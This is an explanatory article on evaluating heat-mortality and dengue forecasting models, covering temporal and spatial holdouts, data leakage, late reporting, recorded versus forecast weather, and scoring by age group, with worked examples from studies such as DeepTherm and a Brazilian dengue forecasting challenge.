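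Leave-one-year-out cross-validation removes one year, trains the model on all the others, and repeats this for every year. It keeps the days of a heatwave together, but it also trains the model on years after the test year. After a big dengue epidemic, many people are immune to the virus type that caused it, so the following season may be small. If 2015 is the test year, a small 2016 in the training data is a clue that 2015 was large. Changes in population and reporting also leak information, because the model can interpolate between the years on either side, while a forecaster has to extrapolate.

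Mills and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one of their models, a climate-driven Bayesian model, with data from 2010 to 2017. When they left out one month at a time and trained on all the others, the forecasts explained 66% of the variation in case rates, and the 95% ranges contained 82% of the true values. When they trained only on earlier months, the results were worse and the model often predicted too few cases. They concluded that it would probably be unreliable for forecasting on its own. In the final test on 2018 to 2021, it came last of the 16 models, with a WIS of 0.52. Leaving out a whole year would have leaked less information than leaving out a month, but the model would still have trained on later years.

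Leave-one-year-out is defensible when the question is not about the future. For example, a researcher checking whether a temperature–mortality curve from other years also describes 2015 can fairly use years on both sides. The method can also make sense when the record is very short. With six summers and at least three training years, rolling-origin evaluation gives three test years, while leave-one-year-out gives six. Oliveira and colleagues cite research in which cross-validation did better than time-ordered tests on short series with stable behaviour, and a later study that found this may not hold for real data.

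A tester who holds out one year and trains on the years before and after it should choose the settings without using the held-out year and report that the score is probably too good. Removing a buffer of training data on each side of the held-out year also helps. Forecaster.Health's curves use temperatures from up to 21 days before, so the buffer there should be at least three weeks. For dengue in Brazil, the held-out year should run from October to October, because a cut in January would split the epidemic in two.

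### Health data that arrived later

The counts for June 2022 are more complete in today's database than they were in June 2022, because late reports have since been added. As explained in the previous section, late reports distort the score. They also distort the model's inputs.

Suppose the true counts for the last three weeks are 100, 120 and 144, so cases are growing by 20% a week. If only 95%, 80% and 50% of the reports for those weeks have arrived, the forecaster sees 95, 96 and 72, and the epidemic seems to be declining. A test on the completed data gives the model the true counts, which weren't available when the forecast would have been made.

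DeepTherm's tests assume that the last 14 days of deaths are complete on the day of the forecast. Xu and colleagues say they don't know how well DeepTherm would work where the data arrive late, as in the United States, where the lag can be months. Mills and colleagues suspect a delay of one to two weeks in Peru. In the Brazilian challenge, there had been three years to complete the June 2022 counts by 2025, but the forecast for 2025–26 had to rely on counts only weeks or months old. The validation seasons were therefore probably a little easier to forecast than 2025–26.

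The best remedy is to save a dated copy of the database every week and run the test on those copies. If no copies exist, the tester can remove the latest weeks from the inputs or reduce their counts by the usual share of missing reports.

### Recorded weather in place of a forecast

Many tests give the model the weather that occurred on the days to be forecast. According to DHIS2's guide, the model receives the future climate data in each test, and the software withholds only the case counts. The resulting score shows how well the model would perform with a perfect weather forecast.

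In *Evaluation of an Early-Warning System for Heat Wave-Related Mortality in Europe*, Lowe, García-Díez and colleagues (2016) used a model to predict which of 54 European regions would pass an emergency mortality threshold during the heatwave of 1–15 August 2003. They set the threshold at the 75th percentile of mortality on warm days. They ran the model first with recorded temperatures, then with temperature forecasts from earlier and earlier dates.

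Their score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a region that passed the threshold than to one that didn't. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Temperatures used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Forecast 1 day ahead | 0.81 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Forecast 4 days ahead | 0.76 | 0.67–0.84 |
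| Forecast 8 days ahead | 0.43 | 0.37–0.50 |
| Forecast 11 days ahead | 0.21 | 0.14–0.29 |

The nearly perfect model's forecasts were no better than guessing at eight days ahead. At longer ranges they were often worse, because the weather model missed the record heat and predicted a local warm spell in southern Italy instead.

These numbers all come from one heatwave. Lowe and colleagues count the lead time to the start of the fortnight, so the "1 day" forecast, which began on 30 July, also had to cover 15 August. They fitted the curves to average mortality over 1998 to 2003 and do not mention excluding August 2003, so the 0.97 is probably not a holdout score.

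Newer results are better. *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2024 and health emergency forecasting* covers Forecaster.Health's skill in the summer health emergencies of 2022 to 2024. According to ISGlobal's *Over 62,700 Deaths Associated with Record-breaking Heat During the Summer of 2024*, the system's alerts for exceptional risk were highly reliable at least a week ahead, and fairly reliable for longer in southern Europe. Using forecast rather than observed weather therefore probably reduces accuracy less now than in the 2003 example, but the loss still has to be measured for each system.

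DeepTherm also needs a weather outlook. It identifies coming heatwaves with a scheme that sorts each day's weather into six types, such as "dry tropical". Xu and colleagues describe their evaluation as real-time, but according to their supplement, they used ready-made codes from the scheme's official website. Those codes are based on the weather that occurred, so the tests used recorded weather types in place of the five-day outlook. Xu and colleagues see no problem with this because the codes derive from weather data that DeepTherm already uses, but that is true only for past days. A real-time forecast would have no weather records for the next five days.

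In the paper's equations, the neural network takes only past deaths and past weather as input. The future weather types determine when there is a heatwave to classify. The leak therefore probably doesn't improve the death predictions, but it removes two kinds of mistake from the scores: heatwaves that the weather forecast misses and forecast heatwaves that never happen.

The hypothetical region with 100 heatwaves shows how much errors in the weather forecast could matter. With no such errors, the model correctly flagged 63 of 70 deadly heatwaves and raised 15 false alarms. Suppose the weather forecast catches only 85% of the heatwaves and predicts 10 more that don't arrive, and the model raises alarms for 78% of those 10, the same rate as for real heatwaves. Correct alarms would fall to about 54 and false alarms would rise to about 21, so recall would drop from 90% to 77% and precision from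 81% to 72%. DeepTherm's real loss could be smaller or larger, and a rerun with archived weather forecasts would measure it.

### Models pretrained on the test years

Some newer forecasting models are pretrained on large collections of time series from many fields. Users apply them directly or train them a little further on local data. Even if the user's training data stop in 2017, the developer's collection may include data from the test years.

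Mills and colleagues used one of these models, TimeGPT, which its developer had trained on more than 100 billion data points. They tested it on data from 2018 to 2021 but don't say when its training data ends. TimeGPT came out in 2023, so its training data may include series from all four test years. Even series other than dengue counts from Peru would be a problem, because temperatures or hospital visits from those years would also give the model information about the test period.

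If there was a leak, it gave no clear advantage here. TimeGPT's WIS was 0.41, slightly worse than repeating the current month's count, though it had the highest AUC of all the models, 0.91, for detecting the first month of an outbreak.

The same question applies to the Brazilian challenge, because Coelho lists Chronos-Bolt, another pretrained model, among the 15 models in the final analysis. Amazon released it in late 2024, after the first two validation seasons had ended. A temporal holdout for such a model should begin after its pretraining data end, or after its release date if the developer doesn't say when the data end.

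### The year is often the real sample size

The Brazilian validation covers 27 states, 52 weeks and three seasons, which makes 4,212 weekly forecasts per model. These forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the main causes of a bad dengue year affect many states at once. *Infodengue para vigilância de arboviroses no Brasil e a iniciativa Infodengue-Mosqlimate* (Codeço, 2025) lists the arrival of new virus types, climate anomalies and the COVID-19 pandemic as large-scale causes of epidemics. A model that misses one of them will be wrong in many states in the same season.

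If the errors of any two states in the same season have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula makes the 81 state-seasons equivalent to about 81 / (1 + 26 × 0.5) = 5.8 independent ones. With three seasons, adding more states or districts can't raise that number above 6. Adding a fourth season for the same 27 states raises it from 5.8 to 7.7.

Heat also affects many regions at once, because one mass of hot air can cover half a continent. The 54 regions in Lowe and colleagues' study are in effect one observation of how well the weather model predicted August 2003. DeepTherm's provincial test has 255 heatwaves, but they come from only seven summers, 2017 to 2023.

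With so few years, one unusual year can dominate the average score. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* reports that the unusually early outbreak of June 2022 was a notable challenge for the system. Testers should therefore report each year's score and the number of events it is based on.

### DeepTherm year by year

Xu and colleagues plot precision and recall for level 1 heatwaves in the cities from 1997 to 2023. They report weaker results in the early years, especially before 2005, then gradual improvement. The best year was 2016, when all seven cities that had heatwaves scored above 80% on both measures. The worst were 2020 and 2021, when about three in ten cities with heatwaves fell below 70% on both. The curves are steady for cities with a continental climate but less so for those on the Mediterranean and Atlantic, where some years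 had no heatwaves.

The plot smooths the results with a three-year sliding window, which hides bad years. If precision in five successive years is 90%, 90%, 40%, 90% and 90%, the three-year averages for the middle three years are all 73%, so one failure looks like a mild, lasting dip. Neighbouring points also share two of their three years, which makes the curve look stable even when yearly precision is not. A claim of "consistent performance" should be judged on the unsmoothed yearly results.

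Unsmoothed yearly scores for single cities would be very noisy because there are only about two heatwaves per city per year (649 city heatwaves over about 27 years and 12 cities). If one of a city's three alarms is false, its precision is 67%, which already puts it in the "below 70%" group. Madrid, Seville and Córdoba account for 65% of the heatwaves, so a yearly total for the twelve cities mostly reflects those three.

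A more useful plot would show each year's hits, misses, false alarms and correct non-alarms, summed over all cities, next to the scores of a constant alarm. The supplement gives these counts only as totals over all years, but Xu and colleagues have published their prediction logs in a code repository, so a tester could make the yearly plot.

The gradual improvement is also hard to interpret without that comparison. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the growing amount of training data, which is plausible. But if a larger share of heatwaves was deadly in later years, precision would have risen even if the model had not improved.

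### What to do with the pandemic years

Xu and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 explains the dip in 2020 and 2021. Dropping years after seeing their bad scores can improve any average, so excluding these two from the test would be questionable, even though a heat model isn't expected to predict a virus.

Dropping two years also wouldn't remove the pandemic from the results. DeepTherm uses a two-year baseline, so the pandemic affects the deadly and harmless labels for 2022 and 2023 too. That brings the number of affected test years to four, more than half of the provincial test. The neural network's weights carry over from year to year, so its training on pandemic deaths affects every later forecast.

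Keeping the pandemic years in a single average has the opposite drawback, because it combines performance in ordinary summers with performance in summers when the death counts include many COVID-19 deaths. A health agency needs to know both. The best solution is to keep every year in the test, show 2020 and 2021 separately, and give the average with and without them. The tester should decide which years count as pandemic years before seeing any scores, using outside evidence such as COVID-19 deaths.

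A good score in a pandemic year also needs careful interpretation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Citywide Dengue Spread Patterns in Singapore Through Hotspot Dynamics*, forecast which neighbourhoods would be dengue hotspots the following week. Their average F-score was 0.79 over 2013 to 2018 and 2020, and 0.83 during the 2020 lockdown, which they take as a sign that the model is robust. But Singapore also had an unprecedented dengue outbreak in 2020, with 35,315 cases. More hotspots raise the base rate, which tends to raise the F-score by itself. Their 2020 data also cover only the period to 3 July.

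### When the best model changes from season to season

The model that scores best can also change from year to year. In a slide titled "Forecast puzzle", Coelho plotted the rank, in each of the 2025 challenge's three validation seasons, of the model that did best over all three. Its rank changed from season to season. The 2024 round had no consistent winner either. Wu, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts*, found similar variation between places and periods in a global study of forecasts one to three months ahead.

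A model can have the lowest average error without being the most accurate in most seasons. In an invented example, model A has case-adjusted errors of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.25 in three seasons, the second of which is an epidemic year, and model B has 0.30, 0.50 and 0.30. Model A is more accurate in two of the three seasons, but model B has the lower average error (0.37 against 0.38) because it did better in the epidemic year. With one more ordinary season like the first, model A would have the lower average.

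Some of the change in rankings between seasons is chance, since three seasons are too few to separate models of similar quality. But part of it is probably real, because a model that extrapolates from past seasons should do well in a normal year and badly in a record one. The rankings also show some consistency. Barcelona Supercomputing Center reports that its model, one of the best in the extreme 2024 epidemic, was again among the top performers in 2025 after an update.

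It would be risky for a health ministry to rely only on last season's best-performing model. Coelho reports that the ensemble of the top five models was more accurate on average than the best single model and more consistent across states. Both results cover only the 2024–25 season, so data from later seasons are needed to test whether the advantage lasts.

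## Holding out places

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a forecast on later dates but in the same places. Many health agencies instead want to know whether a forecast that works in one set of cities will also work in another, where nobody has trained a model yet.

### Local training and transfer

Xu and colleagues tested DeepTherm in twelve Spanish cities and their provinces after training it on each place's own past deaths. An agency in another Spanish city with similar records could train its own version and reasonably hope for similar scores. But these results provide almost no evidence about transfer, which means using a model in a place it never trained on.

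A tester could use the same data to test whether forecasts transfer to new cities by training on eleven cities, forecasting the twelfth, and repeating this for each city. Each province contains its capital, so holding out the city of Toledo means holding out the province of Toledo too.

The tester needs the twelfth city's deaths to score the forecasts, but must decide how much of that record the model may use. DeepTherm needs the last 14 days of deaths and a two-year record for its baseline. If the forecast is meant for cities that have counted deaths for two years, the model can use both, and the tester excludes the city only from the neural network's training. If it is meant for cities that began counting last month, the model can use the 14 days but needs a borrowed baseline, such as the death rate of similar cities multiplied by the new city's population. DeepTherm can't run in a city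 with no daily counts, though a system built on temperature curves could still use a curve from elsewhere.

A county's own past records can make estimates of its deaths much more accurate. In *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google, used a statistical model to estimate deaths from cardiovascular disease in 3,091 US counties in 2023. In one test the model had each county's own deaths for 2013 to 2022, and in the other it had only 2023 deaths from other counties. The table shows the model's average error in deaths per county. The average county has about 300 such deaths a year.

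| Extra data in the model | Error with the county's own records | Error without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 48.4 |
| Census data (age, income, race and so on) | 24.3 | 42.1 |

Without local records the error doubled, and adding census data recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the test with local records also had ten years of data from every other county. A second model, based on decision trees, lost even more accuracy without local records (its error rose from 26.2 to 74.6). These tests removed a random fifth of the counties at a time, so most counties without records still had neighbours with them. Forecasts for an isolated region would probably be less accurate.

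### Copying the planned use

A holdout should copy the situation in which the forecast will be used. The test places should be about as far from the training places, and as different from them, as the places the forecast will serve are.

| Planned use | Test that copies it |
|---|---|
| Next summer in a city with long records | Train on the city's past and score later years |
| Filling in days missing from a city's records | Hold out random days |
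| A district without records, surrounded by districts that have them | Hold out one district at a time |
| A state or country far from any records | Hold out whole states or countries |
| A district that will join the system next year | Hold out the district and all later dates |

*Prediction and Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data* (Watson, Reid and colleagues, 2020) names several of these errors. Imputation error is the error on missing days in a place with records. Interpolation error is the error in a new place among known ones, and extrapolation error is the error in a distant place. Replication error is the error on an entirely new run of the same process, as if the summer happened again with different weather. One model can have four quite different errors on the same data, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which error it estimates.

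### Why neighbours make random splits look good

A random split of city-days puts nearly every city into both the training and test data, which helps the model in two ways.

A forecasting model can learn facts about a place that its inputs don't explain. Suppose heat kills 6 people per 100,000 in city A and 2 in city B because A has worse housing, and the model has data on altitude but not on housing. If A lies at 650 metres and B at 20, a flexible model can learn to predict 6 at 650 metres and 2 at 20. Those predictions will be correct on the held-out days in both cities. But in a third city at 600 metres with good housing, the model will predict about 6 when the answer is 2.

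The model can also learn about the test day from places nearby. Madrid and Toledo are about 70 km apart and usually share a heatwave. If the training data include Madrid's deaths on 15 July, the model can infer a good deal about Toledo's deaths that day.

Watson and colleagues measured the first effect in air pollution data from the 2008 California wildfires. Health researchers train models on monitor data to estimate how much smoke people breathed in places without a monitor. The ozone data had 25,236 daily measurements from 186 monitors. Watson and colleagues compared three models: a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and kriging, which relies on nearby measurements and gives the closest ones more weight.

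In the week of 28 July, the random forest had a mean squared error of 0.042 under a random split, compared with 0.070 for kriging and 0.074 for the regression. When whole monitors were held out, kriging came first, so a researcher who trusted the random split would have picked the wrong model for places without monitors. Most error estimates for ozone rose sharply in the second half of the summer, but the random forest's random-split error stayed about the same and did not reflect a real loss of accuracy.

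*Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches for Models of Spatially Structured Data* (Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) uses 100 simulated landscapes, all generated by the same rules, to show how much random splits can underestimate a model's error. A random forest trained on one landscape had an average error of 0.715 on the other 99. Random splits within a single landscape gave an estimate of 0.440, almost 40% too low, while holding out clusters of neighbouring points gave 0.743.

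### Methods for holding out places

The simplest method is to leave out one region at a time:

1. Remove one region's whole health record, for all years, from the training data.
2. Choose the settings and train the model on the other regions.
3. Give the model only those inputs that the region would have in real use, and save its forecasts.
4. Put the region back, remove the next one, and repeat.
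5. Score each region separately.

With twelve cities, a tester can hold out each city in turn, which takes twelve rounds of training. With thousands of municipalities, a tester can instead hold out a tenth of them at a time. In Watson and colleagues' simulations, both methods came close to the true interpolation error. Holding out a tenth slightly overestimated it, partly because that leaves less data for training.

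In spatial blocking, the tester lays a grid over the map and holds out all the data in one square, so neighbouring places are removed together. Mahoney and colleagues point out two weaknesses: places near the edge of a square still have training data next door, and a square can group places on opposite sides of a river that have little in common. For health data, states or health districts are usually better blocks than squares, because doctors in the same district report to the same office. Large blocks can also remove a whole kind of place. If a tester holds out every Mediterranean city, the model has to forecast humid coastal heat without having trained on it. That test is fair if the model will be used in a new climate, but too hard if it will be used only in Spain.

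A distance buffer also removes training data near the held-out place. To test on Toledo with a 100 km buffer, the tester drops Madrid and trains on the remaining ten cities. The buffer should be at least as wide as the distance over which outcomes are correlated. In Mahoney and colleagues' landscapes, that distance was about 25% of the map's width, and the best settings kept the centre of the held-out area 25% to 41% of the map's width from the training data. Combining blocks with buffers worked best.

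Buffers around single points did no better than random splits there, with an average error of 0.429. This may be partly because the root mean squared error of a single point is just its absolute error, and the average of the absolute errors is never larger than the root mean squared error of all the points together.

Watson and colleagues, by contrast, found that buffers overestimated the error in every simulation. The two results are compatible because Watson and colleagues compared each estimate with the error at unmonitored points on the same map, where a real user would have neighbouring monitors, while Mahoney and colleagues compared it with the error on other landscapes, where there were no neighbours.

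Nearest-neighbour distance matching sets the difficulty of the test from the planned use. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models in R*, describe free software that does it. The original version holds out one place at a time and drops nearby training places until the distances match those in real use. A faster version works with groups:

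1. For every place that the forecast will serve, measure the distance to the nearest training place.
2. Divide the training places into groups, and measure the distance from each one to the nearest training place outside its own group.
3. Sort both lists of distances and compare them.
4. Try many other groupings and keep the one with the closest match.
5. Hold out one group at a time, as with regions.

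Here is an invented example with five districts to serve and five cities with records.

| | Distances in km, sorted | Average gap to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Districts to serve | 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 | |
| Hold out one city at a time | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 50 |
| Hold out groups of neighbouring cities | 40, 60, 80, 120, 140 | 6 |

Holding out single cities would make the test too easy, because the districts are much further from the training data than the cities are from each other. Holding out groups of neighbouring cities comes close to matching the districts' distances. The average gap between the two sets of distances is called the Wasserstein distance. The match holds only for all the groups combined, so Meyer and colleagues calculate one score from all the held-out predictions. That score is an estimate for the five districts as a whole, not for any one of them.

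### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ecologists have debated these methods for years, mostly over maps of things like forests and soils. In 2017 Roberts and colleagues argued that random splits make models look more accurate than they are, because the test points have close neighbours in the training data. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, made the same case with a model of forest biomass in central Africa. Its R², the share of variation it explained, was 0.53 with a random split and 0.14 with a spatial one. R² also fell, from 0.46 to 0.19, for a global map of the number of nematodes (tiny worms) in soil.

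Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argue that trying to make test points independent of training points forces the model to predict far from its data, which the finished map may never require. In their simulation with training points spread randomly over the map, spatial splits greatly overstated the error. They recommend a probability sample instead. The mapmaker picks test locations at random, giving every location a known chance above zero, and then measures them. The average error at those points is a fair estimate for the whole map, whatever the model and wherever its training data came from. Without such a sample, they consider a random split a possible alternative.

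The two sides' evidence conflicts less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wadoux and colleagues' own simulation also found that random splits greatly overestimated accuracy when the training points were clustered. The same four researchers and a fifth later addressed clustered points in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), where they suggest weighting the errors by how densely each area was sampled. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, argues that the two camps measure different things. Wadoux and colleagues want the accuracy of one finished map over a fixed area, while Ploton and colleagues are worried about models that people will use beyond the area of the data.

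Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose choosing the split to suit the area to be predicted. They extended Wadoux and colleagues' simulation, which predicts forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin, and ran it 100 times for each of four layouts of the training points: spread randomly, missing from some areas, clustered, and confined to a different region. Random splits were reliable only for the random layout, and spatial blocks were usually too pessimistic unless the points were strongly clustered. Distance matching gave a reliable estimate in the first three layouts.

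When all the training points lay in another region, every kind of split overstated accuracy, including distance matching. That layout is the closest to moving a forecast to a new country. Madrid is about 2,400 km from Athens, and no split of Spanish cities can test a forecast at that distance, so even a distance-matched split of Spanish data would probably overstate accuracy in Greece.

For such cases, Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend defining an "area of applicability", the places similar enough to the training data for the estimated accuracy to hold. The method measures how much each new place's inputs differ from the training data and sets a limit based on the differences that occurred during cross-validation. In the simulation, the accuracy estimates were more reliable inside this area. A heat-health service could likewise withhold forecasts for any city whose summers are hotter or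 whose population is older than those in its data.

Distance matching looks like the best default when no probability sample exists. But some of the researchers who now recommend it also developed it, and the simulation covers one variable in one region. The method's main principle, that a test should be as hard as the real task, doesn't depend on the simulation.

### From maps to health forecasts

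The warning about random splits applies fully to health forecasts, and so does the principle that a test should match the forecast's planned use. Several other parts of the debate change when the forecast is of deaths or cases.

A probability sample is often unnecessary, because health forecasts cover a short list of regions rather than millions of map squares. All 27 Brazilian states report dengue cases, for example, so a tester can score every state. Sampling becomes useful where records are readily available for only some places. Suppose a country has 400 districts, of which 100, mostly cities, have electronic death registers and the other 300 have paper ones. An agency could draw 20 of the 300 at random and pay clerks to digitise three summers of deaths. The average forecast error in those 20 would be a fair estimate for all 300 over those summers, and better evidence than any split of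 the 100 districts with electronic registers.

Testing a forecast on even a perfect sample of places doesn't show whether it will be accurate in future years. Forest biomass changes slowly, so a biomass map that was accurate last year is probably still accurate. But a heat forecast has to be accurate next summer, and its error will depend on what that summer is like.

Distance in kilometres is also a weaker guide to how similar two places are. Two towns on either side of a border may have the same weather but different hospitals, reporting rules and shares of homes with air conditioning. Linnenbrink and colleagues allow matching on the model's inputs instead of on geography, and these could include summer temperature and the share of people over 80. This accounts only for differences that the inputs record. If the model has no data on air conditioning, two cities can have nearly identical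 inputs and still respond to heat very differently.

Information from neighbours is not always a leak. If a dengue forecasting system will receive weekly case counts from every neighbouring district when it runs, the test should give it those counts up to the forecast date. A buffer that removed them would make the system look less accurate than it is.

The reference forecast has to change too, because a place without records has no value from last year to repeat. Rolf recommends comparing a model with a baseline built from location alone. For heat deaths, that could be the rate in the nearest city with records. If that city had 30 heat deaths per million people and the new city has half a million people, the reference forecast is 15 deaths. A model that can't beat this baseline has learned nothing useful for predicting deaths in new places beyond the effect of location.

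### A cross-state validation of dengue

Studies sometimes use the word "validation" for something other than a holdout. In *Climate and dengue synchronization in southern Brazil*, Gabrick, Batista and colleagues (2026) studied whether outbreaks in different towns peak at the same time. For each week from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share of 74 municipalities in the state of Paraná with an outbreak peak within two weeks. They related this share to the number of days with favourable temperature and rain some months earlier. Their subtitle mentions "cross-state validation", which they did in Ceará, in the north-east, and Minas Gerais, in the south-east.

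In each state, they refitted the regression and chose new delays between climate and dengue. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the rise in the share of towns with simultaneous peaks for each extra day a month between 26 and 29°C.

| State | Delay after rainy days | Delay after days at 26–29°C | Rise per extra day at 26–29°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraná | 2 months | 3 months | 1.4 points |
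| Minas Gerais | 1 month | 4 months | 1.4 points |
| Ceará | 14 months | 6 months | 0.3 points |

This replication shows that climate and simultaneous outbreaks are associated in three states with quite different climates, which is useful evidence that the link isn't specific to Paraná. One part of the pattern did not recur in all three. In Paraná and Minas Gerais, favourable weather also made it more likely that at least some outbreaks coincided, but in Ceará it had no clear effect on this. Gabrick and colleagues suggest that Ceará is warm enough for dengue most of the year and needs no extra trigger.

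The study did not use a model from one state to forecast another, so it provides no evidence that the models transfer. The table suggests that the Paraná model would forecast Ceará poorly. It uses rainfall from two months earlier, while in Ceará the link with rainfall is strongest after 14 months, and its temperature effect is nearly five times as large as Ceará's. A spatial holdout test would keep Paraná's delays and coefficients fixed, use them to predict the other two states, and compare the error with that of a simple seasonal average.

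### One model on three test samples

Muslim and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a different health risk, depression after giving birth. They used survey answers from 332,970 American women who gave birth between 2012 and 2021 to predict which mothers would report symptoms. The basic model used each woman's state, education, smoking, weight and marital status. They then tested whether adding data about where she lived improved the predictions. That data came from a Google model that condenses local web searches, businesses, weather and air quality into 330 numbers.

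The researchers wrote down the analysis plan and set aside three test samples before training any model. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a woman with symptoms above one without. The basic model scored 0.62 in the random sample.

| Test sample | Gain in AUC from place data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the women | +0.0020 | 0.0008 to 0.0031 |
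| Women in states held out of training | +0.0038 | 0.0004 to 0.0072 |
| Births in 2020–21, after training on 2012–19 | +0.0006 | −0.0005 to 0.0015 |

All three gains are tiny. A rise of 0.0020 moves the chance of ranking two women correctly from about 62% to 62.2%. But the gain was largest in the held-out states, which shows why testing on one sample isn't enough. This is probably because the basic model relies on the name of the state, which is useless in a state it has never trained on. The place data covered those states too, which is fair, since a real user could have such data for the whole country. Replacing the place data with random numbers gave worse results, so the content of the place data mattered.

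The table shows how much the model improves on a basic model, which may be less accurate in new states. A larger gain in new states therefore doesn't mean that the model is more accurate there.

The later births are the closest to real use, because every screening programme works on future patients, and the gain there was too small to distinguish from zero. But births in 2020 and 2021 fell in the pandemic, so the effect of passing time can't be separated from the effect of an unusual period. Another limitation is that the place data describe 2022 to 2024, after all of the births, although Muslim and colleagues found that the size of the gain didn't depend on the length of that gap.

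Muslim and colleagues also projected the results to the rest of the world by adjusting the American data to each region's share of rural births and rate of depression. The projection suggested that using the place data could identify about 445,000 more rural cases a year and about 283,000 fewer urban ones. They state that this assumes American score patterns hold elsewhere, which they can't test with American data. Reweighting corrects for a different mix of people, but the results may still not transfer if similar people have a different risk in another country.

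### Holding out place and time together

The depression study tested new states and later years separately. A state that joins a programme next year is both new and later, and neither test covers that. There are four combinations:

| | Years up to the forecast date | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Places in training | Training data | Temporal holdout |
| Places kept out of training | Spatial holdout | Combined holdout |

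Holding out only the place lets information leak into training, because other places went through the same summer. Suppose heat normally adds 15% to deaths during a heatwave, but in 2022 it adds 25% everywhere, for a reason missing from the model's inputs. A tester holds out Toledo and trains on all years from the other cities, including 2022. The model learns that heat was deadlier that year. With a baseline of 40 deaths over the heatwave, it correctly predicts 50 for Toledo. A forecaster in June 2022 would have had data only from earlier years and would have predicted 46. The spatial holdout therefore misses the four-death error that a real forecast would have made.

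A combined holdout removes this leak by adding a place to each step of the rolling-origin evaluation:

1. Choose a forecast date and a region to hold out.
2. Train on the other regions, using only data available by that date.
3. Forecast the held-out region for the next season, and save the result.
4. Repeat for every region, then move the date forward a year and start again.

Holding out each of DeepTherm's twelve provinces in each of the seven test years takes 84 rounds of training. Holding out four groups of three neighbouring provinces instead cuts this to 28, and prevents training data from a province such as Madrid from revealing the heat in Toledo on earlier dates. Each province is still tested only once per year, so the extra rounds don't add independent summers.

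A tester who has run all three holdouts can see where the forecast loses accuracy. If the error is large in new places and small in later years, a few years of local records would probably help. If it is large in later years even in familiar places, local records won't solve the problem, and the money may be better spent on improving weather forecasts or speeding up death reports.

The same data can show how many years of local records a new region needs. The tester starts with a shared model trained on other regions. It gets no records from the held-out region at first, then one, two and five years of them, always ending at the forecast date, and the tester scores the same later seasons each time. A second model trains only on the held-out region's records. The shared model should be more accurate at first, because one summer contains few heatwaves. If the local model becomes more accurate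 after, say, four years, a new region should start with the shared model and can consider its own after that. In regions with small populations, the local model may never be as accurate as the shared one.

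## Scoring age groups and other parts of the population

A forecast can stay accurate in new years and places and still be inaccurate for some groups of people. Heat mostly kills old people, so a score for the whole population mainly measures accuracy for them. Mistry and Gasparrini forecast 1,064 heat deaths in England and Wales for 17–19 July 2022, and 589 of them were among people aged 85 or over, who make up 2.5% of the population.

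### Training on a group or scoring within it

Researchers test age groups in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to retrain the system on each group's deaths and score each version on its own group. This shows whether a dedicated system for, say, people over 65 would work, which matters to a health service considering sending separate warnings to care homes.

The other approach is to keep one finished model and score its errors within each group. This shows whether a service's existing warnings work equally well for every group, which is usually the more urgent question for a service that issues a single warning per region.

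If the model forecasts each group's deaths separately, the tester only has to compare each forecast with that group's deaths. A model that forecasts only the total takes a little more work:

1. Run the all-age model on past heatwaves and save its alarms.
2. Label each heatwave as deadly or harmless for each group, using that group's own deaths and baseline.
3. Score the same alarms against each group's labels.

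Here is an invented result for 100 heatwaves with 78 alarms.

| Group | Deadly heatwaves | Of these, with an alarm | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Under 65 | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The warning misses one in ten heatwaves that are deadly for older people and one in four that are deadly for younger people. A version retrained on under-65s, even with a recall of 95%, would not better protect people who rely on the existing warning.

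### DeepTherm's three runs

Xu and colleagues trained DeepTherm separately on deaths at all ages, deaths under 65, and deaths at 65 and over. The weather data and the method stayed the same, but the network, the baseline and the "deadly" labels changed with the death data.

They report city results averaged over both alarm levels. For people aged 65 and over, precision was 5.5% higher than in the all-age run and recall was 0.3% higher. For under-65s, precision was 4.7% higher, and recall was higher in every city and 16.7% higher overall. They conclude that performance is consistent across age groups.

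Their supplement also gives the hits, misses and false alarms for each city. Added up over the twelve cities, they look like this (the false alarm rate is the share of heatwaves below the level that still got an alarm):

| Level and run | Heatwaves at this level | Alarms | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, all ages | 471 | 536 | 90% | 79% | 64% |
| Level 1, 65 and over | 502 | 543 | 90% | 83% | 61% |
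| Level 1, under 65 | 501 | 624 | 99% | 79% | 87% |
| Level 2, all ages | 308 | 338 | 73% | 67% | 34% |
| Level 2, 65 and over | 375 | 374 | 73% | 73% | 37% |
| Level 2, under 65 | 420 | 580 | 96% | 69% | 78% |

Each run covers the same 649 heatwaves, although the all-age counts for level 2 add up to only 645. The under-65 run raised a level 1 alarm for 624 of them, or 96%, so it was unlikely to miss a deadly one. At level 2 it raised an alarm for 89% of all heatwaves and for 78% of those that did not reach that level.

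At level 2, comparing the three runs with the best constant rule (always or never raising the alarm) reverses their ranking. The skill score for accuracy is 0.36 for all ages, 0.26 for people aged 65 and over, and 0.14 for under-65s. The under-65 run had by far the highest recall but was the least useful of the three. At level 1, all three scores are between 0.05 and 0.09, barely better than raising an alarm for every heatwave.

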